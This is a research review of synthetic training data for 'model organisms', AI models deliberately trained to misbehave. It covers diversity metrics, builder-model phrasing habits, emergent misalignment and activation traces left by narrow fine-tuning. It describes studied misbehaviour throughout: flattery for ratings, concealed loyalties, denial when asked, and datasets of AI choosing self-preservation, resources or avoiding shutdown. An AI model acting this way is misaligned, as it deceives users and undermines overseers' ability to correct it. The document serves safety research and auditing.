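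A bigger concern for organism data is that the embedding may miss differences in motive. For example, an assistant might overpraise a user's poem to get a good rating in one conversation and to keep the user coming back in another. In a third, it might overpraise a business plan to get a good rating. A general-purpose embedding will probably place the two poetry conversations closest together, because they share a subject and most of their vocabulary. A dataset that covers many subjects could therefore get a high Vendi score even if the assistant's motive never changes. Su and colleagues found that the measures could no longer detect differences in subject when they switched to an embedding designed for writing style. They advise checking that an embedding responds to the kind of diversity being measured.

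One way to check whether the Vendi score reflects variety in motives is to rewrite each of 50 conversations twice, changing only the motive in one version and only the subject in the other. If changing the motive barely lowers the similarity to the original, the score measures almost none of that variety.

### Behaviour and motive

An alternative way to measure diversity is to label each item and count the labels. Tripto and colleagues did this for online comments, using classifiers to label features such as sentiment, humour and sarcasm. For misbehaviour, five labels cover most of what a researcher would want to vary.

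| Label | Question for the labeller | Examples from a flattery dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What sets off the behaviour? | The user shares a poem, asks for a rating, sounds upset |
| Act | What does the assistant do? | Praises weak work, leaves out a flaw, agrees with a false claim |
| Motive | What reason does the text give? | A good rating, repeat visits, avoiding an argument, none stated |
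| Victim | Who is worse off? | The user, a third party, the developer, nobody |
| Concealment | How does the assistant hide it? | It doesn't, it denies it when asked, it offers an innocent explanation |

Labellers need a "none stated" option for motive, because conversations often give no reason and labellers who have to guess will tend to pick the most obvious one. The share of items without a stated motive is worth reporting separately, since adding more of them does not make the motives more diverse.

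Researchers can then calculate an effective number for each label. There is a whole family of these, known in ecology as Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to rare types. Order 0 simply counts the types. Order 1 is the entropy-based number used so far. Order 2 is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, and so depends mostly on the common types. Tripto and colleagues use the closely related Simpson index, which is one minus that sum. For the four flattery motives in the earlier example of sharpening, the results are:

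| | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sharpening | 4 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| After sharpening | 4 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The plain count does not change with the sharpening, but it is the only one of the three measures that gives a rare motive the same weight as a common one. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* explains that the plain count of observed types depends heavily on sample size, while the order 1 measure depends on it moderately and the order 2 measure only weakly. It makes sense to report all three and keep the sample size fixed.

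The Vendi score equals the effective number of order 1 when similarity is 1 for two items with the same label and 0 otherwise, because the eigenvalues are then the shares of the labels. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends this link to the other orders.

Measuring the diversity of each label separately can miss correlations between labels. Suppose a dataset has an effective number of 10 triggers and 4 motives. If the motive does not depend on the trigger, the effective number of trigger and motive combinations is 40. If each trigger always appears with one particular motive, it is only 10. Comparing the effective number of combinations with the product of the separate figures shows how strongly the labels are linked.

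This works for pairs of labels but not for all five together. Five labels with ten options each have 100,000 possible combinations, so nearly every item in a sample of 1,000 could be unique by chance. Friedman and Dieng use a similarity function for coloured shapes that avoids this problem. It scores two items 1 if they match in both shape and colour, 0.5 if they match in one and 0 if they match in neither. With five labels, the similarity would be the share of labels on which two items agree, and the Vendi score of the table of pairwise similarities would summarise all five.

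Labelling thousands of items usually requires a language model as a judge, and using one from the same family as the model that generated the data is risky. If the text is vague, such a judge may assign the motive that its family tends to produce, making the data look narrower than it is. It may also fail to detect a habit that it shares with the generating model. How large these effects are for motives is uncertain, but a second judge from another company and a sample labelled by people would help to reveal them. If the judges agree about acts but not about motives, the effective number of motives isn't reliable.

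The judge should label one item at a time rather than rate the diversity of the whole set. People asked for an overall rating tend to confuse diversity with quality, according to *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, and a language model's rating depends on how the question is worded.

### Types that have not appeared yet

A sample of labelled items also contains information about what is missing from it. If many types appear only once, there are probably others that the sample missed altogether. The Good-Turing estimate makes this precise:

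chance that the next item is a new type ≈ f₁/n

Here f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and n is the number of items. If 12 types appear once in 1,000 items, the next item has about a 1.2% chance of being a new type.

A related formula, known as Chao 1, estimates how many types are missing. In the version that Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, apply to fragments of prompts, the number of unseen types is at least about

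f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1))

where f₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. With 12 types seen once and 5 seen twice, this gives 11. It is a low estimate by design. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, found that simple formulas of this kind tend to fall short when the sample is a small part of a population with very uneven shares, which is what a builder with a few strong favourites would produce.

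The 1.2% is also less certain than it looks. A general guarantee quoted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) puts the error, with 95% confidence, at no more than

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(80)/n)

For 1,000 items, this comes to 16 percentage points. The error will usually be much smaller, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution. Even so, a researcher should not treat 1.2% and 2% as different results.

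Labelling mistakes are another source of error. If a judge mislabels 1% of the 1,000 items, giving each a label that appears nowhere else, it creates ten false types, almost as many as the 12 in the example. Schmitz and Rahmann describe the same problem in genetics, where researchers often discard sequences seen only once because they are likely to be reading errors. In a dataset of conversations, a person can easily read and check the 12 items.

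Good-Turing also assumes that items are drawn independently, but documents generated from the same narrative are not. For AuditBench's 40,000 documents for one behaviour, the formula would estimate the chance that one more document from the same narrative contains something new. That chance could be close to zero even if a second narrative would introduce several new motives. Researchers can take one document from each top-level idea when a pipeline has many, but if it has only one narrative, they have to generate more narratives to find out whether those would add anything new.

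Even a perfect estimate would cover only the types that this builder could still produce with these prompts. Spangher and colleagues say the same of their own figures, which cover what their sampling process has not yet drawn, not what any process could find. If a builder never writes about an assistant that behaves well in order to be deployed, that motive will not appear among the types seen once or twice, and the estimate will not include it. A Good-Turing figure near zero therefore means that more sampling with the same builder and prompts would add little new, but the dataset may still miss ways in which a model could be misaligned.

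### Whether the author is recognisable

A source classifier instead tests whether a text reveals which model wrote it. Researchers give the same prompts to several builders, train a classifier on part of the output and measure how often it identifies the right builder on the rest. With four builders and equal numbers of texts, guessing would be right 25% of the time. The test texts should come from scenarios that do not appear in the training texts, because the classifier could otherwise succeed by memorising scenarios. Shaib and colleagues found that syntactic templates differed between models summarising the same reviews, which is a reason to expect that such a classifier can work.

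High classifier accuracy shows that a builder's data has a consistent signature, which an organism could learn along with its fault and a detection method could pick up in place of the fault. Accuracy alone does not establish whether the data is narrow or diverse. A builder could vary its situations, acts and motives widely and still be identifiable by its punctuation, while accuracy might be low because all the builders repeat the same choices.

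Researchers can find where the signature lies by training one classifier on the full text and another on only the five labels. If the second classifier can also identify the builder, the behaviours themselves are characteristic of that builder, and paraphrasing the text will not remove the signature.

### Choosing a baseline

An effective number of 2.4 motives can only be called high or low by comparison. Tripto and colleagues compare generated comments with human ones in three ways. Dispersion is the variation within a set. Coverage is the share of human patterns that also appear in the generated set, with common patterns counting for more. Alignment is how closely the generated set matches the human distribution. Raising the temperature until the builder writes nonsense would increase dispersion without improving coverage.

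One human baseline was a collection of more than 2 million YouTube comments. Nothing comparable exists for documents about a fictional assistant's secret loyalty, so researchers have to choose among imperfect substitutes. They can compare the dataset with what another builder produces from the same prompts, which shows whether the first builder is unusually narrow but would miss any narrowness they share. They can check coverage against a list of real incidents, though it includes only failures that were noticed and reported. They can also have people write a few hundred scenarios from the same instructions, which is the fairest comparison and the most expensive. The choice can affect the conclusion, and critics of *Artificial Hivemind*, a paper on how similar different models' answers are, have disputed its baseline.

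The instructions provide another reference point. If the researchers supply ten key facts about the behaviour and tell the builder to stick to them, the effective number of acts can hardly exceed ten. A result of nine would mean that the builder used nearly all the variety the instructions allowed, while a result of three would mean that it neglected most of the list.

### A protocol for an organism dataset

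The following steps would take one dataset through all these measures.

1. Draw 1,000 items at random, and a second sample with one item from each top-level idea. Replace names that the prompt required, such as PRISM-4 and Nexus Research, with a neutral placeholder.
2. Prepare baseline samples of the same size. At a minimum, give the same prompts to a builder from another company, and have people write some scenarios if the budget allows.
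3. Cut copies of the texts to equal length. Report the compression ratio for words and for parts of speech, self-repetition, self-BLEU and the original average length.
4. Calculate the Vendi score with cosine similarity and two different embedding models. Rewrite 50 items to test whether each embedding responds to a change of motive.
5. Label the full texts for trigger, act, motive, victim and concealment, using two judges from outside the builder's family. Have people check 200 items, plus every item whose type appears only once.
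6. Report effective numbers of orders 0, 1 and 2 for each label, the effective number of trigger and motive combinations, and the share of items with no stated motive.
7. Calculate the Good-Turing estimate on the sample with one item per idea. If there is only one narrative, generate several more and count the new types they add.
8. Train source classifiers on the text and on the labels alone, and test them on unseen scenarios.
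9. Repeat the random draw several times to see how much each score varies by chance, and ignore differences smaller than that.

The results indicate which stage of the pipeline to change. If the wording is repetitive but the labels are as varied as the baseline's, revising the documents may be enough. If the wording is varied but the effective number of motives is low, the researchers need new narratives or scenarios, because rewording the existing ones would not change the motives.

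## Which behaviours, motives and phrases a builder model repeats

No one appears to have published a full set of such measurements for an organism dataset. Researchers therefore have to use studies of ordinary chat, fiction, insults and role-play to infer what builder models repeat. These studies give strong evidence about wording and stock details, weaker evidence about behaviour, and almost none about motive.

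### Phrasing

Each model's phrasing is consistent enough that a classifier can usually identify which model wrote a single response. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each. They then trained a new classifier on each of several altered versions of the responses.

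| Text given to the classifier | Share of responses attributed to the right model |
|---|---|
| Original response | 97% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation or formatting | 89% |
| Formatting marks only, such as headings and bullet points | 73% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-4o mini | 91% |
| Translated into Chinese | 92% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58% |
| Guessing | 20% |

Part of the signature is in openings and stock phrases. The first token alone gave about 50% accuracy. GPT-4o tends to use "certainly" and "overall", while Claude tends to use "according to the text" and "based on". Paraphrasing should remove many such phrases but barely lowers the accuracy, which suggests that models also differ in what they include and how much detail they give. Length is not the main explanation, because accuracy fell only from 96% to 93% when four smaller models were told to answer in one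 paragraph of at most 100 words. If a second model rewords an organism's training documents, much of the builder's signature will therefore probably survive.

Sun and colleagues also measured repetition directly. Two responses from the same model to the same prompt had an average word-overlap score of 0.66, compared with 0.50 for responses from two different models.

These 2024 models were answering ordinary requests, not playing a misbehaving assistant. But the habits probably carry over to organism data, since classifiers trained on one collection of prompts were 88 to 99% accurate on three others. Language models can detect these habits too. According to *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025), models are best at identifying text from their own family, many with over 90% accuracy, which is another reason to choose judges from outside the builder's family.

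### Names, settings and plots

Elara, the missing woman in the three stories that Zhang and colleagues printed, is one of a few characters that several companies' models share. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo, using five prompts such as "Write a story." At least one of the same 11 words appeared in 88% of the stories. Half contained a lighthouse, and a quarter had a character called Elias, a name about 900 times as common in these stories as in a collection of 2,700 recent novels. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

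Prompts this short show a model's defaults, and a detailed prompt might produce different behaviour. Hamilton and Mimno mention that more complex prompts led to similar behaviour, but their main results cover only short prompts.

The stock words seem to come from a small part of the training data. In OLMo 3's public post-training data, only 3,053 of 78,958 stories contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3% among the stories used for supervised fine-tuning, 8% in the preference data and 11% in the reinforcement learning data. This fits the idea that later training amplifies a few stock words, but the study did not retrain the model without those stories to see whether the words disappeared.

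Models also repeat character names. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, counted names in 44,782 stories from 20 models, in four languages. When nothing was done to reduce repetition, two characters drawn at random from the same group of stories had the same name 7.3% of the time on average, about as often as if the group used only 14 equally common names. The most common names varied by model and language.

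Banning the favourite names just led the models to settle on new favourites. It also more than halved the share of names that appear in civil registries, so many of the replacements were presumably invented. Mozo Quesada and colleagues instead asked for several sets of names and penalised any that had already appeared often. This reduced the chance of a match to 0.4%, so the models could evidently produce far more names than they did by default.

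A pipeline that produces 40,000 documents about a fictional AI system needs many invented researchers, companies and users, so the builder model has many opportunities to reuse the same ones. Repeated names are easy to replace. It would be harder to fix a dataset in which the same kind of person always discovers the fault, or the assistant always gives the same excuse. The fiction studies make such repetition plausible, but they did not cover excuses or motives.

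### Insults

*So let's replace this phrase with insult...* (Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko, 2025) provides evidence about harmful text from a study that used generated insults to train models to remove insults. The team modified the internal activations of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Cogito models so that they would not refuse, then asked them to turn neutral sentences into toxic ones. They trained BART, a small text-rewriting model, on each set of sentence pairs and tested it on toxic sentences from ParaDetox, a human-annotated collection. The score, J, combines how well the rewrites remove toxicity, keep the meaning and read as fluent English.

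Human data gave the highest J, at 0.481. Synthetic data scored between 0.428 and 0.459 when made from ParaDetox's own neutral sentences, and between 0.322 and 0.362 when made from negative reviews. One obscenity appeared 15,413 times in Qwen3 32B's text and accounted for 56% of all uses of its five most common insults. The top insult's share was 42% in the human data and 41% in Llama 3 8B's text, so only one of the two builders with published counts repeated its top insult proportionally more than people did.

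The paper's own figures give little support for its conclusion that a lack of varied insults caused the lower scores. The ParaDetox-based sets contained between 293 and 367 different insults, compared with 390 in the human data. Among these synthetic sets, more variety did not go with better scores. Llama 3 72B used the fewest different insults, but its data led to a higher score than Llama 3 8B's, which had 342. One set based on reviews had 386 different insults, almost as many as the human data, and scored only 0.338. The human data also had an advantage because its training sentences came from the same collection as the test sentences.

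The study shows that removing a model's refusals does not guarantee varied harmful text, so the helpful-only Claude in AuditBench may still have acted out each behaviour in the same few ways.

### Whether safety training flattens bad behaviour

Developers train assistants to be honest and kind, which could make them poor at depicting dishonest or unkind characters. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models play 800 fictional characters, a quarter of them villains. Language-model raters started from a score of 5 and deducted points whenever a character acted out of keeping with its profile. Scores averaged 3.21 for moral paragons and 2.62 for villains, with most of the drop between flawed but well-meaning characters and selfish ones.

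The models also tended to replace scheming with open aggression. Given a scene in which a manipulative queen confronts an equally calculating king, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with shoving and threats. In the paper's ranking of traits, hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness lowered villains' scores the most. If builder models do the same in organism data, researchers who ask for a subtly manipulative assistant may get an obviously hostile one, which is much easier to detect.

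The two models AuditBench used for its narratives and scenarios, Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranked 16th and 10th of 18 entries at playing villains. They may still have written good data, because writing a news article that describes a fault is a different task from acting it out, and most of AuditBench's behaviours are milder than villainy.

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, but they did not compare any model before and after it. Their explanation also doesn't fit well with the average penalty being higher for villains described as loyal (3.74) than for deceitful ones (3.54), since there is no obvious reason for safety training to suppress loyalty. Complicated characters may just be hard to play. The study is reasonable evidence that models depict deceit poorly, but its evidence about the cause is weak.

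### What the builder has read about AI

A builder's ideas about misbehaving assistants may also come from its training data. Fiction and safety research describe many AI systems that scheme, deceive or seek power, and a builder that has to invent a motive could easily reuse one from these sources.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on text about AI affects how it behaves. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. Each base model answered questions in the role of an AI assistant, choosing between an aligned and a misaligned action. The added documents covered the situations in one set of questions and none of those in the other. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

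| Text about AI in the training data | Situations in the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The results for removing text and for adding aligned examples are good evidence that training text shapes a model's behaviour. Adding misaligned examples had a much weaker effect. It raised the rate of misaligned choices only in the situations that the documents covered. The resulting 51% is close to the 50% expected from random choice, so the model may only have lost its slight tendency to choose the aligned action. After further training as an assistant, this model made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on unaltered data.

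The experiment by Tice and colleagues measured what the models themselves chose to do, and a builder that would never resist shutdown could still write about an assistant that does. The experiment therefore supports the claim that text about AI influences a model, but not the claim that such text narrows the misbehaviour a builder invents.

The researchers' method shows how a few motives can dominate a dataset without mode collapse. They wanted misaligned options that would help with a wide range of goals, such as self-preservation, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from existing safety texts, including the forecast *AI 2027* and Anthropic's blog posts. Six models from several developers then wrote documents about 2,671 of these questions, with an average of 2,780 misaligned documents for each. The builders had some freedom over motive, because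 each document had to explain why the AI rejected the other option. But a story about an AI that designs its own successor suits some motives much better than others.

### How varied the misaligned answers are

An organism can misbehave in more ways than its training data shows, because in emergent misalignment a model trained on one narrow kind of harmful answer also misbehaves on unrelated questions. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to write three datasets in which a user asks a harmless question and the assistant gives bad medical advice, encourages dangerous sports or recommends risky investments. After training on one of these datasets, Qwen 32B gave misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions 18 to 39% of the time. In some answers, it told users to start a pyramid scheme or murder their husband.

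Language-model judges scored how much each answer referred to medicine, sport, finance or code, to test whether the organisms were merely repeating the topic of their training data. After training on the sports data, 90% of the misaligned answers were not about sport, and training on the medical data did not make answers more medical. Financial answers were common whatever the training data, partly because some questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", are about money.

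This is good evidence that the misbehaviour is not confined to the topic of the data, but only weak evidence that the misbehaviour itself is varied, because a model that answered every question with a plan to dominate humanity would also pass the check. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure variety directly. They suggest scoring answers separately for honesty, malice and respect for social norms, which is similar to labelling acts and motives.

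Later work suggests that the misbehaviour is less general than the reported rates imply. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* (2026) argues that the usual scoring counts answers as misaligned when they only carry over the training topic, such as risky investment tips in reply to a question about wishes. When a stricter judge scored models trained on ordinary datasets, the misalignment rates fell. A reader commented that an overall rate can also hide the fact that a model is misaligned on only one subject, such as gender roles.

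The spread also depends on how closely a question resembles the training data. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B on wrong career advice and found very different rates of misalignment across 44 questions. The rates were generally highest for questions about safety and harm, which the paper considers closest to the training data. When *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) changed only the format of the data, from advice to code or the reverse, misalignment dropped significantly.

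The builder may not be the reason several organisms misbehave in the same way. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found that general misalignment fits the harmful training data better than misalignment limited to the data's topic, and is more robust to small changes in the model. Training on quite different datasets may therefore produce much the same general misalignment. Researchers who want to know whether a builder writes a narrow range of data have to examine the data itself, because an organism's behaviour also reflects the model they trained.

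### Who narrowed the behaviours

In many organism datasets, the builder model did not choose the behaviour. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini to write documents claiming that language models add type hints (notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds) to Python code if and only if AI researchers are evaluating them. The researchers prompted both models to be "as creative as possible" with tone and style, but every document had to describe the same behaviour and trigger.

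Something similar happens in longer pipelines. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* asked GPT-4.1 for one to ten documents on each of its 33,000 ideas. If each number in that range was equally likely, the total would be about 180,000 documents, all elaborating on eleven key facts.

The five labels for misbehaviour help separate the researchers' choices from the builder's. The table applies them to four datasets, based on an interpretation of the published descriptions and prompts rather than a count of labels in the documents and conversations. "Open" means the description does not specify this, so the builder could decide it or leave it out.

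| Dataset | Trigger | Act | Motive | Victim | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice, from Turner and colleagues | A harmless question about medicine, sport or money | Gives harmful advice | Open | The user | Open |
| Type hints | Evaluation by AI researchers | Adds type hints | Open | Nobody | Open |
| Misaligned AI, from Tice and colleagues | A high-stakes decision | Takes the misaligned option | Mostly survival, resources or avoiding shutdown | Depends on the situation | Depends on the situation |
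| Secret Loyalty, from AuditBench | A policy discussion | Subtly favours Russia | Open | The user, and perhaps the public | Denies it and offers an innocent explanation |

On this reading, the researchers fixed the general trigger and act in three of the four datasets. In the third, they set the kind of choice the AI would face, and Opus 4.5 filled in the situations from safety texts. The researchers therefore caused much of the narrowness in behaviour, often deliberately. An experiment on whether a model recognises that it is being evaluated needs one clear behaviour, because twenty would make the results harder to interpret.

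This weakens the claim that builder models narrow the range of faults researchers study, but it leaves open how much they narrow each fault. GPT-4o chose which bad medical advice to give, and Opus 4.1 chose the key facts for each AuditBench behaviour. The researchers could influence such choices too. A version of the medical data in which the assistant tells users to eat a rusty nail caused much more emergent misalignment than one in which it wrongly recommends iron supplements.

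Motive was open in three of the four datasets, so a builder's habits could matter most here. Where the text states no motive, the organism can learn only from the act. No published count shows how often the builders supplied a motive in these datasets, or which motives they preferred.

The researchers' choices and the builder's are also harder to separate than they appear in the table. Language models are trained on many of the papers that safety researchers read. When an AI that resists shutdown appears in both the researchers' ideas and the builder's output, the idea may have come from the same source, and replacing the builder would not change it.

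### Experiments that come close to changing only the builder

There still appears to be no published experiment that changes only the builder and compares the misalignment that results.

Sun and colleagues came closest in design. They gave the same prompts to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, then fine-tuned one copy of the Qwen2.5 7B base model on each set of answers. A classifier told the two copies' responses apart with 98.9% accuracy, so changing only the builder gave two otherwise identical models clearly different styles. But the data was ordinary chat, and the test did not measure whether the copies behaved differently in ways that matter for safety.

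Other studies measure misalignment but vary too many things at once. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found less misalignment after training GPT-4o on insecure code than on bad advice. The likely reasons it gives are that the data was generated differently and that the model tends to reply with code, which the scoring does not count as misaligned. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares training methods using both generated data and existing collections, which differ in far more than who wrote the text. One of these collections, HelpSteer3, had a duplication rate of around 36%, so avoiding a builder model does not ensure variety.

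*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, 2026) studies subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's misalignment from data that looks harmless. In ordinary fine-tuning, the student learns to reproduce text that the teacher wrote. Askin also used distillation, in which the student learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities, so the text can come from another source. With the same teacher, different text changed how much misalignment the student acquired, but the teacher determined which subjects and tasks the misalignment affected most.

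If organisms learn from explicit examples in the same way, the choice of builder could affect where a fault appears even when researchers have specified the fault. That is a large assumption, because Askin's teacher was misaligned, whereas a builder is usually a normal model playing a misaligned one.

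## Traces that uniform training data leaves in the organism

Sun and colleagues' experiment showed that a model picks up the style of whichever builder wrote its training data. Uniform data can also change how an organism processes text unrelated to its fault. For example, if an organism was trained on false claims about baking, its processing shifts towards baking even on the first few words of a random web page.

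*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found such traces across 33 organisms. It is the best evidence that narrow training data affects the organism. But it mostly concerns data that is narrow in subject, and researchers usually choose the subject, so we can learn much less from it about builders' habits.

### Reading the training topic from unrelated text

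A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. Minder and colleagues ran 10,000 ordinary texts through each organism and through the model from which they had trained it. They recorded the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens, then calculated for each position j

δ_j = average over all texts of (organism's activations − original model's activations)

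Averaging over thousands of unrelated texts cancels most of what is specific to any one text. The result, δ_j, is the change that occurs regardless of the organism's input.

People can't interpret δ_j by reading its numbers, so the team used two methods to interpret it. In one, called Patchscope, the researchers give the organism a prompt in which a few words are each paired with a copy of themselves, followed by a question mark. They replace the activations at the question mark with a scaled copy of δ_j and look at the words the model then rates as most likely to come next. A language-model grader judged 20% to 80% of the top 20 words to be relevant to the training data, depending on the type of organism and the model. For an organism trained on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

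The other method is steering, which adds a scaled copy of δ_j to the activations at every token while the organism answers an ordinary request. When the steered finance organism was asked for a clean joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began "Triple the risk to make returns?" The steered answers were generally much closer in meaning to the training data than the organism's unsteered answers.

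The 33 organisms came from four families, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

| Family | Organisms | What they learned from |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | 20 | Documents asserting one of five false stories, such as wrong baking advice or a Kansas abortion ban that voters in fact rejected |
| Emergent misalignment | 6 | Turner and colleagues' bad advice on medicine, sport or money |
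| Word-guessing game | 6 | Conversations in which the model hints at a secret word without revealing it |
| Subliminal learning | 1 | Lists of numbers that pass on a love of cats |

To check that they were not reading too much into the words, Minder and colleagues gave them to an auditing agent based on GPT-5, along with some steered answers. The agent could also ask the organism and the original model five questions. It identified the broad training objective for 91% of the organisms. Without the activation results, the best agent did so for 39%, even with fifty questions. This criterion was lenient, since for a synthetic-document organism an agent only had to name the subject, such as baking. Agents with the activation results got most of the specifics right for 30% of the organisms, compared with 1% for the best agent without them.

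The trace is also strong compared with the effects of ordinary training. In one test, the team compared the finished organism with the base model instead of the assistant, so the difference included all of the assistant training as well as the false fact. The agent did about as well as before. When the team compared ordinary assistants with their base models, they found little or no trace of the assistant training. Three models adapted to understand medical, food or satellite images had a weak trace, and their training examples were less alike than those of the organisms. This pattern suggests that narrow data causes the trace, although the image models also differed from the organisms in other ways.

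### Why a constant theme leaves a trace

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. Suppose that 1% of the words in a set of documents are about baking, compared with 0.01% in ordinary text. A model can predict the documents better by raising the probability of baking words in all text, without identifying the topic. This would make it worse at predicting ordinary text, but the training data contains no ordinary text, so training doesn't penalize the change.

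If this is right, removing the trace should make the organism worse at predicting its training documents and better at predicting ordinary text. The team tested this by resetting the organism's activations along the direction of δ_j to the original model's values. With d as δ_j scaled to length 1, the new activations are

h_new = h_organism − (h_organism · d) d + (h_original · d) d

The middle term removes the organism's activation along that direction, and the last term adds the original model's activation along it. All other directions stay the same. The researchers then measured the loss, which is higher when a model predicts text worse.

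Loss on the training documents rose in all three models the researchers tested. Loss on ordinary text fell in Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, as the overfitting account predicts. In Gemma 3 1B it rose slightly, by about as much as when they reset other directions for comparison. They suggest that training had changed Gemma's activations so much that restoring the original values in any direction does some damage.

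Resetting activations could be harmful in itself, so the test needed comparison directions. The researchers made these by subtracting the original model's activations at one random token in chat data from those at another, which gives directions that the model uses. Resetting activations along them had almost no effect in Qwen and Llama. This is good evidence that the organism uses the trace to predict its training data, and fairly good evidence that doing so makes it less accurate on other data. The test covered only synthetic-document organisms built on small models, so it is less certain whether the same explanation holds for organisms trained on conversations or for a 70-billion-parameter organism.

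### Diluting the training data

One remedy is to add ordinary text, so that training penalizes the model for expecting baking words everywhere. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 synthetic documents and added up to 80,000 web documents. Adding one web document for every ten synthetic ones reduced the trace substantially. At equal numbers, the agent's average grade was no higher than the grade for naming the subject. At two web documents for each synthetic one, steered answers resembled the training data about as little as normal answers did, although some relevant words still showed up in Qwen3 1.7B.

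Mixing in web documents also weakened the false belief. The researchers scored belief by averaging the results of multiple-choice questions, open questions and a comparison of the true and false accounts. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace vanished at one web document for every ten synthetic ones, but the belief score dropped as well. The drop was considerably smaller in the other two models. Training on fewer synthetic documents likewise weakened both the trace and the belief. Blocking the trace's direction during training removed only a modest part of the trace.

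It is surprising that so little ordinary text helps so much. In the baking example, if the model had to use a single rate of baking words for all text, adding one ordinary document for every ten synthetic ones would lower the best rate only from 1% to about 0.91%. More probably, even a few ordinary documents train the model to predict baking words only when the text is about baking. If so, dilution mainly stops the theme from spreading to unrelated text and leaves the synthetic documents as repetitive as before. In the most diluted organisms, resetting the trace's direction still raised the loss on the synthetic documents about half as much as in the undiluted organisms.

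Dilution has also failed in at least one later test. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) applied the Patchscope method to 19 organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery*, all built on the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The table gives the share of words that a grader considered relevant to the target behaviour. These percentages are not directly comparable with Minder and colleagues' figures, which come from the most revealing position.

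| Target behaviour and training method | Target data only | With unrelated data added |
|---|---|---|
| False baking advice, synthetic documents | 22.5% | 25.2% |
| False baking advice, transcripts | 0% | 0% |
| Bringing up Italian food, synthetic documents | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Bringing up Italian food, transcripts | 0.2% | 0% |
| Bringing up Italian food, DPO | 5.5% | 0% |
| Bringing up submarines, transcripts | 3.1% | 0.2% |

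Adding unrelated data nearly eliminated the trace of Italian food but did not weaken the trace of the baking documents, which was by far the strongest. The reason is unclear. The table also suggests that training on transcripts leaves a much weaker trace than training on documents, although the emergent misalignment organisms learned from conversations and had clear traces. When Minder and colleagues retrained some of those organisms with ordinary conversations added, the trace weakened, but the agent with access to it still beat the best agent without it. The organisms also remained misaligned, and how misaligned they were depended far more on the subject of the bad advice than on the added conversations.

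Data added to an organism's training can also leave traces. Wang and colleagues trained organisms to show demographic biases when answering medical questions, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, and tried adding general chat data to the training. In all six comparisons, the added data made the organism's reasoning easier for a language-model judge to distinguish from the original model's. Organisms trained with a heavily formatted chat collection used bullet points in 11.1% of their reasoning, compared with 1.5% for the original model. Those trained with a terser collection wrote half as many lines as the original. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against adding chat data unless there is a specific need for it.

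Some researchers prefer to scale back the change that training made to the organism's weights. In one organism that recommended overly aggressive treatment for young patients, keeping 80% of the change preserved the bias and brought the organism closer to the original model on other measures. At 60% or less, the bias became too weak. Scaling back takes less work than writing more varied data, but it doesn't add any behaviour or motive that the data lacked.

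### Fictional names in ordinary answers

Some organisms bring up their training data unprompted, so researchers can sometimes see what an organism learned from without access to its activations. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal note from 2026 based on two to three weeks of work, reports this for several of the AuditBench organisms. When asked what inspired the author of an unnamed book, the Flattery organism cited the social dynamics around PRISM-4, the fictional assistant in its training documents, and mentioned the assistant's habit of offering personalised praise.

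To measure how common this was, the team collected 18,584 completions from the Qwen3-14B organisms trained on synthetic documents, without a system prompt telling them to be PRISM-4. PRISM-4 or its fictional maker, Nexus, appeared in 15.2% of the completions. Some mentions are reasonable, since the organisms learned to play PRISM-4 and might well name it when asked about themselves or about AI. The team examined 300 of the completions with such mentions, and in 41% the prompt had nothing to do with AI, technology or the model's identity. If that sample is representative, about 6% of all completions brought up the fiction when the prompt gave no reason to. About half of these also described the hidden behaviour as though it were an established fact.

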